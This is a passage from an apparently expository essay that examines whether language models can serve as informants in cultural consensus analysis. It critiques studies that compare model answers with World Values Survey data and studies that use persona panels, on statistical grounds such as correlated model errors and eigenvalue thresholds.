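| Well-being | 0.44 | −0.03 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 | +0.20 | 0.48 | +0.15 |
| Economic values | 0.28 | +0.14 | 0.32 | +0.08 |

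On corruption and religious values, the models mostly gave the same answers as people but agreed on them more strongly, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. They found a consensus gap on well-being in single-culture countries, where the models rarely matched people's answers and agreed with one another much less than people did. On science and economics, the models agreed with one another more than people did, but mostly on different answers from people's.

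When Pothugunta and Lalor repeated the analysis for each prompt separately, the prompt's wording affected the results less than the subject did. This partly answers the objection from Carpenter's readers. Larger models generally had larger differences in variance explained. The ethnic diversity of the countries mattered little. When they corrected for the number of domains tested, the two groups of countries differed significantly only in the variance explained on well-being.

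### Why the models might agree more than people

The people surveyed gave their own views, while most prompts asked a model how someone from the country would answer. Suppose 70% of a country's people would answer "yes" to a question and 30% "no". Two randomly chosen people then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. But ten informants who know the country well should all predict "yes", and so agree completely. Perfect knowledge of the country would therefore produce more agreement than the survey found among people, which would look like consensus inflation.

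Psychologists who study culture make the same distinction. *The impact of bilinguality and language context*, a study of words such as "probably" in health communication, separates what most members of a group think from what members assume most of the group thinks. Pothugunta and Lalor compare models' answers about what most of a group thinks with people's answers about what they themselves think. The comparison would be fairer if they also asked people how someone from their country would answer.

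The consistency figures are based on very few questions. The appendix lists five each for corruption, well-being and science. With five countries in each group, each figure covers 25 comparisons, and all six figures for these domains are multiples of 1/25, as expected. The models therefore matched people on 22 of 25 answers about corruption in single-culture countries and 20 of 25 in multi-culture ones.

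Having only five questions also makes the variance explained hard to interpret. A respondent's five answers can vary around their own average in only four independent ways, so a table of correlations between respondents has at most four nonzero eigenvalues. The largest must therefore account for at least 25% of the total, even if everyone answers at random. Random answers would give about 32% with 60 respondents and about 27% with 1,000. If the survey sampled about 1,000 people, the models would seem about five points more united than people only because there are fewer models.

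Rounding affects the domains differently because the corruption questions have four options and the science questions have ten. On four options, averages of 2.6 and 3.4 both round to 3 and count as a match. On ten, averages of 7.4 and 7.6 round to 7 and 8 and count as a mismatch, although they are much closer together. So the models' poor match with people on science could be partly due to the longer scale. Averaging can also produce an answer that hardly anyone gave, as it would have with the psychiatrists' scores. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that averaging and rounding are a shortcut and that a proper model of ordered answers exists.

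The well-being questions are about experiences rather than shared beliefs. They ask how often in the past year the respondent or their family went without enough food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. Most people in Japan or the Netherlands can probably answer "never" to nearly all of these, so they agree strongly. Experiences probably vary more in Peru or Colombia. This could explain why people agreed so much more than the models in one group of countries and not in the other, even if the models understand both kinds of culture equally well.

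The size of the consensus gap could also depend on whether the analysis compared people by correlations or by match rates, because the two methods treat people who answer "never" five times differently. Pothugunta and Lalor describe a table of correlations, but a correlation is undefined for someone whose answers don't vary. According to Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane (2017) in *AnthroTools*, the software that Pothugunta and Lalor used compares respondents by match rates, and by that measure such people agree perfectly with each other.

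Finally, the sixty rows come from only ten models, six rows each, so they are not independent respondents. Half come from Qwen models. Pothugunta and Lalor also set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's answers, to zero. If the rows' errors were as strongly correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the sixty rows would be equivalent to 60 / (1 + 59 × 0.39) = 2.5 independent respondents. The first eigenvalue would then reflect the models' shared mistakes about a country as well as their shared knowledge of it.

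The human side of the comparison also has a problem, because Pothugunta and Lalor fit a single answer key to each country, including the ones they call multi-culture. A low share of variance explained could mean that people answered carelessly or that the country has two groups with firm and opposite views. The eigenvalue ratio might help distinguish these cases, but they report the variance explained instead. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, which used the same software to study people, reports the ratio, the number of competence estimates outside the range from 0 to 1, and how well the fitted model predicts agreement between pairs of respondents.

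### Four personas on one model

A researcher can also create several respondents from a single model by describing a different person in each prompt. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) did this to move a model's moral judgments closer to those of a particular country without retraining it. They tested the method on dilemmas in which a vehicle will hit one of two groups that differ, for example, in size or age.

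Each of 20 countries has four descriptions, called personas, written from World Values Survey data. Three represent young, middle-aged and older people, and the fourth represents the country as a whole. The same model answers each dilemma under all four personas, and the average of those answers shifts its final answer.

Such a panel could fail by splitting into four unrelated caricatures, or by collapsing into one voice. To check for the former, Dao-Sy and colleagues treated the personas as informants who each answered 310 dilemmas, and computed the eigenvalue ratio for every country. To check for the latter, they counted the dilemmas on which the four personas didn't all choose the same side:

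| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Median eigenvalue ratio | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| Countries with a ratio above 3 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Dilemmas that split the personas | 8.9% | 10.9% |
| Agreement between two personas | 95.2% | 94.0% |

They conclude that each panel has one coherent consensus and has not collapsed. In one country, the personas split on a third of the dilemmas.

Such a panel would be unlikely to fail the eigenvalue test. Suppose every pair of personas agrees on a share M of the dilemmas. With two options, the corrected match rate is c = 2M − 1, and the table for four personas has one eigenvalue of 1 + 3c and three of 1 − c. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the next exceeds 3 when c exceeds one third, or equivalently when M exceeds two thirds. At 95% agreement, the ratio is 37. If the persona descriptions had no effect on the model's answers, the four rows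 would be identical and the ratio would be infinite.

The test also assumes that informants answer independently, but the four personas are one network with different instructions, so any error in the network can show up in all four, and their agreement would not reveal it. Dao-Sy and colleagues found such an error in Qwen2.5-7B. Even after their correction, in all 20 countries the model chose to save the larger group less often than people did, by an average of 16 percentage points.

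Agreement among the personas also didn't predict where the model was closer to people. For each country and each of six moral preferences, Dao-Sy and colleagues compared the personas' disagreement with the distance between the unadjusted model and people. The correlation was 0.06 for the smaller model and 0.02 for the larger one.

The personas may not represent their countries very well either. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the panel descriptions from another country chosen at random, the smaller model's distance from people's preferences rose only from 0.356 to 0.357, while the larger model's rose from 0.395 to 0.412. The correct descriptions did better than the random ones in only 11 or 12 of the 20 countries. In another check, the answers adjusted for a country were no closer to that country's preferences than to those of countries assigned at random. Dao-Sy and colleagues accept that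 the profiles are not faithful portraits.

These results suggest that much of the consensus in each panel comes from the model itself. A researcher could test this by putting all 80 personas in one table. If the ratio stayed high, the personas from different countries would share one answer key. The researcher would also need to know how much people in those countries agree, because they may share many of these preferences.

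Dao-Sy and colleagues also tried weighting the personas by reliability, which they estimated from the personas' answers alone. The weights often collapsed onto a single persona because several personas gave nearly identical answers.

The usual cutoff of 3 can also reject a sample that satisfies every assumption. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane simulated 5,000 surveys in which eight independent people with a shared answer key and a competence of 0.6 answered eight questions with three options each. Only 1.2% of the surveys had a ratio above 3, yet four copies of one model would pass the same test. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane suggest that the cutoff may need to depend on the size of the survey, and their software lets researchers compare real data with simulated surveys of the same size. This comparison would help with the five-question domains but not with the personas, which, unlike the simulated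 informants, aren't independent.

### One model in several languages

One model can also give different answers when the language of the prompt changes. *MAKIEval* (2025) uses "cultural consensus" to mean how similar the foods and other cultural items in a model's answers are across languages. This measure has no answer key or competence scores. When ChatGPT wrote about food, its answers were most alike between pairs of European languages and between Japanese and Korean.

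In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared one model's civic and moral judgments in several languages with survey data. The judgments varied with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. A researcher who treated each language version as an informant from a different country would be studying variation that comes from the model.

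### Can a language model be an informant?

Romney and colleagues wanted to recover knowledge stored in the minds of a culture's members, whereas a language model has learned from text by and about those members. Carpenter notes that text on the internet over-represents people of certain ages, incomes, countries and personality types. Models trained on much the same text will agree about a culture, and their consensus will mostly recover what that text says about it.

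Adding the models to a sample of people doesn't remove this problem, because models and people can do badly on the same questions. *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus* (Domanski, Rudinger and colleagues, 2024) asked 64 people and two models to decide which of two speakers a third one resembled, based on their short spoken descriptions of sports. The speakers were museum visitors who considered themselves experts or novices. People were right 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and GPT-4 58%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4's accuracy on each question correlated with people's at 0.61. The researchers already knew the speakers' self-ratings, so they didn't need to estimate an answer key. But in a consensus analysis that did, such shared difficulty would break the assumption that all questions are equally hard.

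According to the 1986 paper, informants' raw answers should be strongly correlated if the data fit the theory, because everyone draws on the same answer key. But if the researcher marks each answer right or wrong, the correlations between informants' marks should be close to zero. Language models can fail this test badly. Kohli's correlation of 0.39 is between marks of this kind, and Kohli found that shared difficulty alone would have produced only 0.06.

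Pothugunta and Lalor have published their code and data, so anyone could apply this test to the World Values Survey study, using each country's most common answer as the key and marking the 60 rows against it. If the marks were nearly uncorrelated, one could reasonably treat the rows as separate informants about the country. If they were strongly correlated, the models' agreement would be weak evidence about its people, and adding another Qwen model would hardly strengthen it.

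Consensus analysis can still describe the models themselves. A developer may want to know whether ten models give the same answers about science and technology, regardless of what people think. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the models agree because they know the same facts or because they learned from the same text. The developer has to choose the models carefully, because an answer key estimated from ten models, five of them Qwen, will lean towards Qwen's answers.
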